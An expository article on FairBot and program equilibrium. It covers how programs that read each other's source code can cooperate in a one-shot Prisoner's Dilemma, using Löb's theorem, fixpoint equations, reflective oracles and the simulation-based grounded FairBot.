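# FairBot: the rule "cooperate with those who cooperate with me" and its fixpoint equation F(X) = X(F)

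## The game between programs and the logic it uses

FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against another program, when each can read the other's source code. Its rule is "cooperate with those who cooperate with me". If F is the program, X is its opponent, and F(X) is what F does against X, the rule can be written as F(X) = X(F). This equation doesn't determine what F does against its own copy, because F(F) = F(F) holds whether the copies cooperate or defect. The usual form of FairBot therefore cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 then implies that the copies cooperate. The idea was developed on the internet forum LessWrong from 2010, and its standard treatment is a paper that came out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

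### Why defection wins when nobody can read anybody

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose once between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Each cell below gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the argument for defection by cases. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gets one more point by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, and the same is true for Column because the game is symmetric. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

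The argument holds Column's choice fixed while Row's varies. This is reasonable if neither player can inspect the other, because Row's decision then can't affect Column's, and in a single round there is no later move to punish a defector.

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. J. V. Howard later compared them to two good students who work the same sum and must arrive at the same answer. Row and Column will therefore make the same choice, and each gets 2 if they both cooperate but only 1 if they both defect. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and held that knowing the other player to have similar abilities is enough to support it. As Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, that last claim is highly controversial among decision theorists. Row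 cannot check that Column reasons the same way, and if Column follows the dominance argument instead, Row cooperates and gets 0.

### Letting the players read each other

We can let the players inspect each other instead of assuming they are alike. In the 1980s Ken Binmore suggested modelling players as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play, though he later rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Slepnev's draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) has a clean definition of the resulting program game. The two players write programs X and Y, each of which accepts the source code of another program and returns C or D. The referee runs X on the source code of Y and Y on the source code of X, then uses the outputs X(Y) and Y(X) as the players' moves and assigns payoffs from the table above.

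Two programs need no reading at all. CooperateBot returns C and DefectBot returns D, whatever the input.

In this game, the human players choose programs. The dominance argument fails here because the opponent's move may depend on which program a player submits. CliqueBot uses this dependence by comparing the opponent's source code with its own, returning C if the two texts are identical and D otherwise.

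A program can obtain its own full source code through a trick called quining. It cannot simply store the full text, because a text that contained itself as a proper part would be longer than itself. Instead, it stores a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with the template itself. Following that instruction produces the program's complete source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that the trick works in general, so a definition may mention "this program's own source code".

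Here is what Row earns with each of the three programs.

| Row submits | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Among these three, CliqueBot never does worse than DefectBot and once does better. (Among all programs there is no such guarantee. Somebody could write a program that cooperates only with exact copies of DefectBot, and it would pay DefectBot 3 and CliqueBot 1.)

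Mutual cooperation between two CliqueBots is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching programs alone. Slepnev's draft proves this as follows. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the deviator gets at most 1. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only with copies of itself. Players need not cooperate, however, because two DefectBots are also at an equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot.

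Several people found CliqueBot independently. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and Howard in 1988. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues mention in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee used the language of recursion theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the program in 2004, pointed out that it forms an equilibrium, and named the subject program equilibrium.

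### What one comment does

If one of the two players adds a comment to the file (a line that the computer skips when it runs the program), there are two possible outcomes, and both are bad.

Suppose a player adds a comment to a copy of CliqueBot. If the player also adds it to the stored template from which the program rebuilds its own text, the edited program and the original each find that the other's text differs from their own. Both defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 2. If the player forgets to update the template, the edited program still compares its opponent with the old text, so it cooperates with the original. The original defects because the edited file doesn't match its own text. It therefore exploits the edited program, whose player gets 0 while the other gets 3.

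Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" because it does not cooperate with opponents that work exactly as it does but are formatted differently or written in another programming language. Barasz and colleagues picture a population of such programs as an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A programmer can reduce the problem by giving the program a list of acceptable texts, but the list has to be written beforehand, so two programs can cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other. Nakayama extended Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as copies, which lets it cooperate with more opponents, but only those that fit its definition of "similar".

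Some programs use cruder methods in practice. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of open-source programs in which many entrants cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a particular string, which served as a promise to cooperate. He doubts that this makes sense on reflection. A program can include the string and defect anyway, earning 3 points each time. He still thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when little computing power is available for analysing the opponent.

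All of these programs look at how the opponent's code is written, but it would be better to respond to what the opponent does. One way to learn this from the source code, without relying on its exact wording, is to prove it. To do that, the program needs a system in which to write proofs.

### Peano Arithmetic, and how it comes to be about programs

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Its axioms specify that zero is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and how addition and multiplication work. A further family of axioms allows proof by induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. Finding a proof can take ingenuity, but a computer can always determine whether a given list is a proof by checking each line.

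PA is a theory of numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how it can also express facts about programs and proofs, by encoding them as numbers. Any text can be encoded this way, much as a computer stores letters as codes. In a toy scheme, 0 has the code 11, S ("the successor of") has 12, the plus sign has 13 and the equals sign has 14. The sentence S0+S0=SS0, which says that one plus one is two, becomes 121113121114121211. Facts about the text then become facts about the number. For instance, saying that the sentence ends in the symbol 0 amounts to saying that its number leaves remainder 11 when divided by 100.

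Proofs are lists of sentences, so the same method assigns numbers to them, as it does to the source code of programs. "The number n encodes a correct PA proof of the sentence with number m" is then a relation between two numbers. Like the remainder example, this relation can be written in arithmetic, because checking a proof is a mechanical procedure and arithmetic can express every step, but the formula is much longer.

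Numbers can also encode runs of a program. X cooperates with Y if some number encodes a complete run of X on the text of Y that ends in the output C. So X(Y) = C is a sentence of arithmetic. If the run does end in C, PA proves this sentence, because a finished run is a finite record that PA can verify. In formulas, X(Y) stands for this sentence, so the negation of X(Y) means that X defects.

Barasz and colleagues remove programs from the proofs altogether by using formulas of PA with one free variable as agents. X(Y) is the formula X with the Gödel number of Y substituted for the variable, and X cooperates with Y if the resulting sentence is true of the natural numbers. This avoids much of the bookkeeping about how long each proof search runs.

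### "PA proves p" and □p

Logicians write □p, read "box p", for the sentence "there is a number that encodes a PA proof of p". This sentence is easy to confuse with the claim that PA proves p, and nearly everything about FairBot depends on distinguishing the two.

"PA proves p" is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that a proof of p exists. □p is a sentence inside PA, built from numbers, sums and products, and it can appear as a line in a proof. If PA proves p, then PA also proves □p, because the proof of p has a number and PA can prove that this number meets the condition in □p. One would also like to go from □p back to p inside PA.

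PA can prove that a program defects without proving that PA contains no proof that the program cooperates. DefectBot is an example. PA easily proves that DefectBot, a one-line program, defects against any given X. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates with X". Proving that PA contains no proof of that sentence would therefore establish that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, does prove that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Barasz and colleagues describe the difference between proving defection and proving that there is no proof of cooperation as essential, and it determines the outcome of some of FairBot's matches.

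### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and found that PA can neither prove nor refute it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, as Bailitis (2024) recounts in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*: what about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability? Such a sentence might be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and neither supposition leads to a contradiction on its face. Löb answered in 1955 that all such sentences are provable. The theorem that now carries his name is slightly more general:

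If PA proves "□p implies p", then PA proves p.

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* uses the sentence 2+2=5 as a test case. With this sentence as p, "□p implies p" becomes "if PA proves 2+2=5, then 2+2=5". Anyone who trusts PA will accept this conditional, and it is true, because PA has no proof of 2+2=5 and a conditional with a false first half is true. But suppose PA could prove the conditional. PA also proves that 2+2 is not 5, so it would prove that 2+2=5 is not provable. By Löb's theorem it would also prove 2+2=5, and so contradict itself. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove the conditional. Since a proof that 2+2=5 is unprovable would amount to a proof of PA's consistency, Gödel's second theorem follows as a special case.

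This difficulty does not arise with 2+2=4. PA proves 2+2=4 outright, so it also proves "if 2+2=4 is provable, then 2+2=4" without using the assumption that 2+2=4 is provable.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" only when it already proves p, so the implication never gives PA a new theorem. This restriction applies even when p is true. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is true but has no proof in PA, so PA cannot prove that if the theorem is provable, then it is true.

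People usually read the theorem as a limit on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, but it also provides a way to get PA to prove a statement p. It is enough for PA to prove the apparently weaker claim that p is true if PA proves p. A programmer can arrange this by writing a program that acts when it finds a proof that it will act.

### Where FairBot came from

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong as cousin_it, posed two puzzles of this kind in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). In the easy one, a program searches all proofs up to some very large length for a proof that the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. Slepnev's answer was that it returns 1, though many people first guess 0 because the search seems circular. One can prove from the code that if a short enough proof of "this program returns 1" exists, the program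 returns 1. The reasoning behind Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof does exist.

In the harder puzzle, two programs, A and B, read each other. A searches for a proof that A and B return the same value, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. B does the same, perhaps with a different proof system and a different limit on proof length. Slepnev argued that they cooperate. He called the argument tentative because he had studied the subject for only four days, and later worked it out with explicit length limits on the wiki page *AI cooperation in practice*.

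In the comments, capable readers repeatedly confused truth with provability. One objected that the rule breaks down against an opponent that always defects, which the thread called the Defection Rock. If A defects, both have made the same move, so A should have cooperated; if A cooperates, their moves differ, so A should have defected. Slepnev replied in *AI cooperation in practice* that A simply defects. A cooperates only if it finds a proof that its move equals the Rock's. If A cooperated, that statement would be false, and a correct proof checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. The objector might then ask why A doesn't find this very proof that both defect, and so cooperate. The proof assumes that A's proof checker is correct, which we can assume when reasoning from outside A's proof system but which A cannot prove within it.

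The 2010 program looks for a proof that the two moves match, whereas today's FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. Slepnev continued to work on the idea, and by May 2012 he was drafting a paper about programs that cooperate with any similar enough implementation of the same algorithm, even if its coding style or comments differ. CliqueBot fails in this case. Barasz and colleagues credit the finished result, that FairBot cooperates with itself, to an unpublished draft by Slepnev and reproduce the proof with his permission.

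MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history based on conversations with the people involved, describes how the rest was developed. Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, had been trying to turn a decision theory by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, into a definite program, later called Masquerade. In August 2012 Slepnev told him that Löb's theorem created a fatal flaw in it. LaVictoire repaired it the next month by letting the program move between proof systems of different strength. At the MIRI workshop of April 2013, the participants altered Masquerade until they had a class of programs that act on what they can prove about their opponents. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software to compute how any two of them play, and Paul Christiano found PrudentBot, which cooperates under stricter conditions than FairBot does.

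LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June 2013. That December, Benja Fallenstein noticed that the draft had not properly shown that the outcome between two such programs depends only on their logical description, and supplied a fix. The revised paper appeared in January 2014 with six authors. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised the paper's central result on this kind of cooperation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and have automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

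## The rule as a plain equation: what it leaves open and where it fails

Read literally, FairBot's rule is the plain equation

F(X) = X(F) for every opponent X.

The equation is a condition on F, and trying particular opponents shows how much it determines. CooperateBot(F) = C, so F has to cooperate with CooperateBot, and DefectBot(F) = D, so F has to defect against DefectBot. F is not a copy of CliqueBot, so CliqueBot defects against F, and F has to defect against it too.

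In these three matches the opponent's move doesn't depend on what F does, so F can copy it. Because F and its opponent always make the same move, they earn either 2 each or 1 each. No opponent can exploit F, but F gives up the 3 points that DefectBot and CliqueBot earn against CooperateBot.

### Two solutions for F against its copy

When X is F itself, the equation becomes F(F) = F(F), which is true whether the copies both cooperate or both defect. Similarly, if two people each promise "I'll go to the party if you go", they keep their promises whether they both go or both stay at home.

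The problem also arises for two separately written programs, F and G, that both satisfy the plain equation. F's equation gives F(G) = G(F) and G's gives G(F) = F(G), which is the same condition. The two moves have to match, but they can be either C and C or D and D.

Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself, and let h be the function that maps a guess about the copy's move to the rule's reply. A fixpoint of h is a move x with h(x) = x, where guess and reply agree. FairBot copies its opponent's move, so h(C) = C and h(D) = D, and both moves are fixpoints. If we rank D below C, D is the least fixpoint and C is the greatest. The words "cooperate with those who cooperate with me" allow a programmer to take either one. Taking the least fixpoint means reading the rule as "defect unless something forces cooperation", and taking the greatest means reading it as "cooperate unless something forces defection".

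Alfred Tarski proved that every order-preserving function on an ordered set of this kind has a least and a greatest fixpoint. Here, preserving the order means that raising the guess from D to C never lowers the reply from C to D. The opposite rule, which cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, reverses the order. Its h swaps C and D, so it has no fixpoint.

### An opponent that no halting program can match

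No program that always halts satisfies the plain equation against every opponent. The proof uses a program U that follows the opposite rule. U obtains its own text by quining, runs its opponent on that text and returns the opposite of the opponent's move.

Suppose F halts on every input. Then F(U) is either C or D. When U meets F, it runs F on U and returns the opposite move. Therefore U(F) differs from F(U), and F violates the equation against U.

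The equation still fails if a tournament admits only programs that always halt, which would exclude U because it never halts against its own copy. For any always-halting F, we can write an opponent that ignores its input, runs F on its own text and returns the opposite of F's move. This opponent always halts because F does, and its move against F again differs from F's move against it.

The equation can fail in two ways here. If F cooperates with U, U defects and F gets 0. If F defects, U cooperates and F gets 3. So an always-halting program can remain unexploitable only by exploiting U.

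The underlying difficulty is that two deterministic players cannot always predict each other perfectly. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic machines with unlimited computing power and can read each other's code. If the first chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But then the first should have predicted tails and chosen tails too. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting perfectly.

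Binmore concluded that a machine can predict another perfectly, but not while also playing the game. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that even a device that decides which ordinary programs halt would not solve the problem, because players that use the device are no longer ordinary programs, and the device cannot predict them in general.

### Copying by running never ends

The most direct way to implement the rule is for F to run its opponent on F's text and return whatever the opponent returns. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, which both answer immediately. But when F plays a copy of itself, it runs F on F, which runs F on F again, and so on, so no run ever returns a move for the referee to score.

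This is how a recursive definition behaves when nothing stops the recursion. We can find what such a definition computes by assuming at first that no call returns anything, then repeatedly applying the definition and noting which calls now return an answer. The first pass gives F's results against CooperateBot and DefectBot. F(F) never gets an answer, because each pass only copies its previous result. "No answer" is therefore a third solution of F(F) = F(F), alongside C and D. It is the least of the three, because the ordering used here places it below both C and D.

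The copying program doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because it doesn't always halt. Against U, it runs U, which runs F again, and so on, so neither program returns a move. If we count two missing moves as equal, the copying program satisfies F(X) = X(F) against every opponent.

A deadline would end the regress. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post on program games, describes a program called BudgetBot that runs its opponent for one second, copies the result if there is one, and defects otherwise. When BudgetBot meets its copy, the outermost clock starts first and therefore runs out first, so both copies defect. If the default were cooperation, the copies would cooperate, but the program would also cooperate with any opponent that waits two seconds before returning D.

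The same post also describes an attempt to avoid the regress by running the opponent against CooperateBot instead. This run ends quickly because CooperateBot doesn't simulate other programs. But the opponent can see which program it is facing, so it can cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against the program running the test. The simulation therefore has to show the opponent the same text it will face in the real match, which for F is F's own.

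### Cooperating with a probability

We can remove the contradiction with U by letting programs randomise. From here on, F(X) is the probability that F cooperates with X, so 1 replaces C and 0 replaces D. In the payoff table of the previous section, a player's expected payoff is then

1 + 2 × (opponent's probability of cooperating) − (own probability of cooperating).

U's rule becomes U(X) = 1 − X(U). Let x be the probability that F cooperates with U. U must then cooperate with F with probability x under the plain equation and 1 − x under its own rule. So x = 1 − x, and both cooperate with probability 1/2. Each earns 1.5 on average.

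Every continuous function h from the interval [0,1] to itself has a fixpoint. Since h(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, it must equal 0 somewhere in the interval. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The function that swaps C and D has no fixpoint because there are no values between them.

So far this settles only one match. FairBot needs to satisfy the equation against all opponents at once, including opponents that react to FairBot's reactions to others. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, asked in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) what a collection of agents would have to look like to make room for such behaviour. Each agent has a policy, which assigns to every agent the probability of cooperating with it. He wants two things:

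- Policies are continuous, and they change continuously with the agent. Altering either player slightly alters the probability only slightly.
- Every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

In mathematical terms, he asks for a topological space S with a continuous surjection from S onto the space of continuous functions from S to [0,1].

Such a space would contain something close to FairBot. For any agent A, the policy "cooperate with B as often as B cooperates with A" is continuous, so some agent A′ has it. But A′ copies how B treats A, while FairBot must copy how B treats FairBot. To make A′ and A the same agent, *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) strengthens the second condition. Whenever each agent is assigned a policy in a continuous way, at least one agent must be assigned the policy it already has. Garrabrant calls a map with this property "ubiquitous".

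The stronger condition implies that FairBot exists. Suppose each agent B is assigned the policy "cooperate with A as often as A cooperates with B", for all A. By the condition, some agent already has the policy assigned to it. Garrabrant calls this agent a true FairBot because it cooperates with every A with exactly the probability that A cooperates with it. Replacing each probability in the assignment by 1 minus that probability gives UnfairBot, which obeys the same rule as U. When FairBot and UnfairBot play each other, both cooperate with probability 1/2, as computed above.

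Requiring policies to be continuous rules out some strategies. A commenter on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* observed that agents with continuous policies cannot play Matching Pennies perfectly, because the best reply jumps from one side of the coin to the other as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same restriction excludes the policy "cooperate if the opponent cooperates more than half the time, and otherwise defect".

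### What became of the open problem

A diagonal argument like the one about U does not rule out such a space. The general form of these arguments is a theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere. In a setting with suitable function spaces, if a collection S maps onto all the functions from S to some set of values, then every function from that set of values to itself has a fixpoint. When the values are C and D, the function that swaps them has no fixpoint, so no such map exists. When the values are in [0,1] and the functions are continuous, there is always a fixpoint, so the theorem yields no contradiction. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* notes that replacing the interval with a circle brings the contradiction back, because rotating a circle moves every point.

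A commenter on that post later announced a positive answer, using uncountably long strings of bits. Alex Mennen found that the construction needed two topologies on the same set of agents, where Garrabrant had asked for one. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, keeps the two-topology construction as a separate result and claims a proof that the answer to Garrabrant's original question is negative. The idea is that Lawvere's theorem constructs its fixpoint explicitly, while Brouwer's in general does not, so the surjection would have to encode all the missing information.

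One step of this proof looks doubtful, because it requires a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that has no fixpoint within a model of RCA₀, a weak axiom system for analysis. RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, which supplies a fixpoint in one dimension. It fails to prove Brouwer's theorem only in two or more dimensions. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes the scope of McCallum's results but doesn't reproduce the proofs, so it doesn't settle the matter. Every ubiquitous map is surjective, so if McCallum's conclusion is nevertheless right, the stronger condition fails too and the space in Garrabrant's proof doesn't exist.

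*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a mathematical universe in which the whole numbers map onto all infinite sequences of numbers from [0,1]. If we treat each whole number as an agent and each sequence as its policy, this map is the kind of surjection Garrabrant wanted. Brouwer's theorem does follow from Lawvere's in this universe, but unlike in ordinary mathematics, the law of excluded middle and a weak form of the axiom of choice both fail.

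### A true FairBot with a reflective oracle

A different construction supplies a true FairBot within ordinary mathematics, though not on an ordinary computer. A reflective oracle is a device that programs can consult about each other's behaviour, including the behaviour of programs that consult the same device. A query consists of a program that returns 0 or 1 and a threshold r. The rules are as follows:

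- If the program returns 1 with probability greater than r, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than r, the oracle answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly r, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. The third rule makes this possible. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If it returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer "yes", and the program would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer "no", and the program would always return 1. The only consistent probability is 1/2, and at that value the oracle can answer "yes" half the time.

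The oracle only compares a probability with a threshold, but FairBot can use these comparisons to reproduce the probability exactly. Let q be the unknown probability that X cooperates with F. F starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the oracle on whether q is above the midpoint, 1/2. F then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it cooperates if the answer was "yes" and defects if it was "no". On tails, it repeats the procedure with the upper half of the interval if the answer was "yes" and the lower half if it was "no".

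For q = 0.75, the first answer is "yes", so F cooperates with probability 1/2. Otherwise it continues with the interval from 0.5 to 1. There q is the midpoint, and F cooperates half the time from that point whichever answer it gets. The total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. The same calculation works for every q. Each stage ends the process with probability 1/2, so F needs two questions on average and finishes with probability 1, even against its own copy. Garrabrant says that reflective oracles already provide a true FairBot, and may provide everything else he wanted from his space of agents.

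F(F) is still undetermined. If F cooperates with a copy of itself with probability p, the oracle returns p and F then cooperates with that probability, so the equation is p = p. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies it, whereas the version without probabilities had only two solutions.

The existence theorem guarantees a reflective oracle for each of these numbers. Its second part lets us fix an oracle's answers to some queries in advance and still find answers to all the others that obey the rules. For any p, we can fix the answers about F against F to fit that value. F's behaviour against its copy depends only on these answers, and they make it cooperate with probability p, so the answers are correct. The theorem then supplies the answers to all other queries. One reflective oracle therefore makes the copies cooperate, another makes them defect, and a third makes them cooperate 30% of the time.

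All the programs have to consult the same oracle, so the choice of fixpoint must already have been made for all of them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025), which uses reflective oracles to give players consistent beliefs about each other, describes such an oracle as selecting a fixpoint that is common knowledge. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but without any signal that it has settled.

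Access to an oracle doesn't lead to cooperation by itself either. Fallenstein and colleagues also build agents that use the oracle to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, holding the other players' choices fixed. They prove that these agents play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

### The grounded FairBot

A small change to the copying program ends the regress and determines F(F). *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) studies the grounded FairBot, or G, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

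Let p be the probability that G cooperates with its copy. With probability ε it cooperates at once, and with probability 1 − ε it copies a program that cooperates with probability p. So

p = ε + (1 − ε)p.

Subtracting (1 − ε)p from both sides leaves εp = ε. For any ε above 0, however small, dividing by ε gives p = 1, so the copies always cooperate. At ε = 0 the equation is p = p again.

G runs its copy, which runs another copy, and so on, until one of them cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain then copies that move, so the result is C. The probability that the chain hasn't ended within n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The process therefore ends with probability 1 and gives exactly one answer, whereas the recursion for F(F) gave none.

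If ε = 0.1, the first run leads to a second with probability 0.9, to a third with probability 0.81, and so on. The mean length of the chain is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/0.1 = 10 runs, of which nine are simulations nested inside the first. The referee starts one chain for each player, so a match takes 20 runs on average. About one chain in a hundred is longer than 44 runs. A smaller ε makes the chains longer, with a mean of 100 runs at ε = 0.01.

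Against DefectBot, G cooperates only when it does so outright, which happens with probability 0.1. On average, G earns 0.9 and DefectBot earns 1.2. G earns slightly less than it would under the plain equation, so it is slightly exploitable.

Let x be the probability that G cooperates with UnfairBot. UnfairBot runs G and does the opposite, so it cooperates with probability 1 − x. G's rule gives x = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − x), so x = 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and UnfairBot cooperates with probability of about 0.474. For general ε the solution is x = 1/(2 − ε), which approaches Garrabrant's 1/2 as ε approaches 0. This match also ends with probability 1, because every second program in the chain is a copy of G, which may stop the chain.

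| Opponent of G (ε = 0.1) | G cooperates | Opponent cooperates | Payoff to G | Payoff to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| UnfairBot | 0.526 | 0.474 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No opponent in the table earns more than 2 against G, and no other opponent could. Suppose an opponent cooperates with G with probability q. It receives G's text in both the simulation and the real match, so it can't behave differently in the two. G therefore cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q, and by the payoff formula the opponent earns 1 + 2(0.1 + 0.9q) − q = 1.2 + 0.8q. This reaches its maximum of 2 at q = 1. Submitting G against G is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also states. For general ε the opponent earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, so the equilibrium requires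 that ε not exceed 1/2. Above 1/2, G cooperates unconditionally so often that an opponent earns more by defecting.

Oesterheld compares G with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game when read from the innermost run outwards. The innermost program cooperates, and every later one copies the move before it. He generalises the construction to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

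The opening move alone determines which fixpoint is selected. A program that defects outright with probability ε, and otherwise copies its opponent, cooperates with its own copy with probability p = (1 − ε)p, so p = 0 for any ε above 0. If the program instead cooperates with probability 0.3 whenever it doesn't copy, it cooperates with its own copy 30% of the time. All these outcomes satisfy the copying rule, and G cooperates with its copy because its programmer gave it a cooperative opening move.

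G responds only to what the opponent returns, so unlike CliqueBot, it is unaffected by comments or spacing in the opponent's file. People in the field call equilibria between such programs robust, but Oesterheld said on AXRP that robustness is still an intuitive notion with no formal definition. For instance, it is unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5% more often. G also needs no proof about its opponent, which matters if the opponent is a large neural network that nobody can analyse.

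### Which equilibria simulation can reach

G works well for two players but less well for three. A program that simulates both of its opponents starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, or 1.8 when ε = 0.1. This is more than one, so the runs multiply and may never end. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this. But if that opponent defects in the simulation, the program can't determine whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

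Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, repair this and ask how many outcomes programs of this kind can sustain. Their benchmark is Tennenholtz's 2004 theorem about programs that compare texts. Such programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that some choice of strategies produces, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible, and it is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

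In the repaired design, a program sets the simulation's depth before starting it. It reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.08 and ε is 0.1, the count is two. The program then simulates all the players twice, first on the list starting at 0.08, where the count is zero, and then on the list starting at 0.35, where it is one. It replies to the resulting two-round history. Every simulated program has a smaller count than the program that runs it, so the nesting must end. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

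Cooper and colleagues show that if all the players read the same random list, their programs can sustain every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the minimax amount. This includes combinations that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

Without shared randomness, the answer depends on the game. The full range is still available if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has this form: a player gets 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player does. Both players must get more than 1, so programs that simulate each other can sustain any pair of cooperation probabilities in which each is less than twice the other. Full cooperation meets this condition, but so do many lopsided arrangements. For example, Row can always cooperate while Column cooperates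 60% of the time, which gives Row 1.2 and Column 2.4.

In other games, the programs cannot achieve some outcomes because a player can defect at random in a way that is hard to punish. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A defector runs off with 14, but at most two can succeed, and lower-numbered pirates go first. The others can punish defection by defecting too or by hiring lawyers. Two lawyers enforce a split that leaves everybody with 9, but one lawyer has no effect on a defector.

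Suppose Pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout the simulations its program runs. The others run their own simulations with their own random numbers, so each detects a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of whether Pirate 1 really defects in the match. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces if they respond to detection by hiring lawyers, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are better than 10, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs, although it is one when they share a random list.

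More flexible simulation helps in some games. In one trust game, Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to Player 2, who receives double and can keep all $6 or return $4. If Player 1 simulates Player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, Player 2 gains by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time, which yields $2.25 on average instead of $2. If Player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return $4, the same strategy yields about $1.69, and Player 2 does best by always returning $4. The programs that fix their depth in advance by the random list cannot sustain this outcome.

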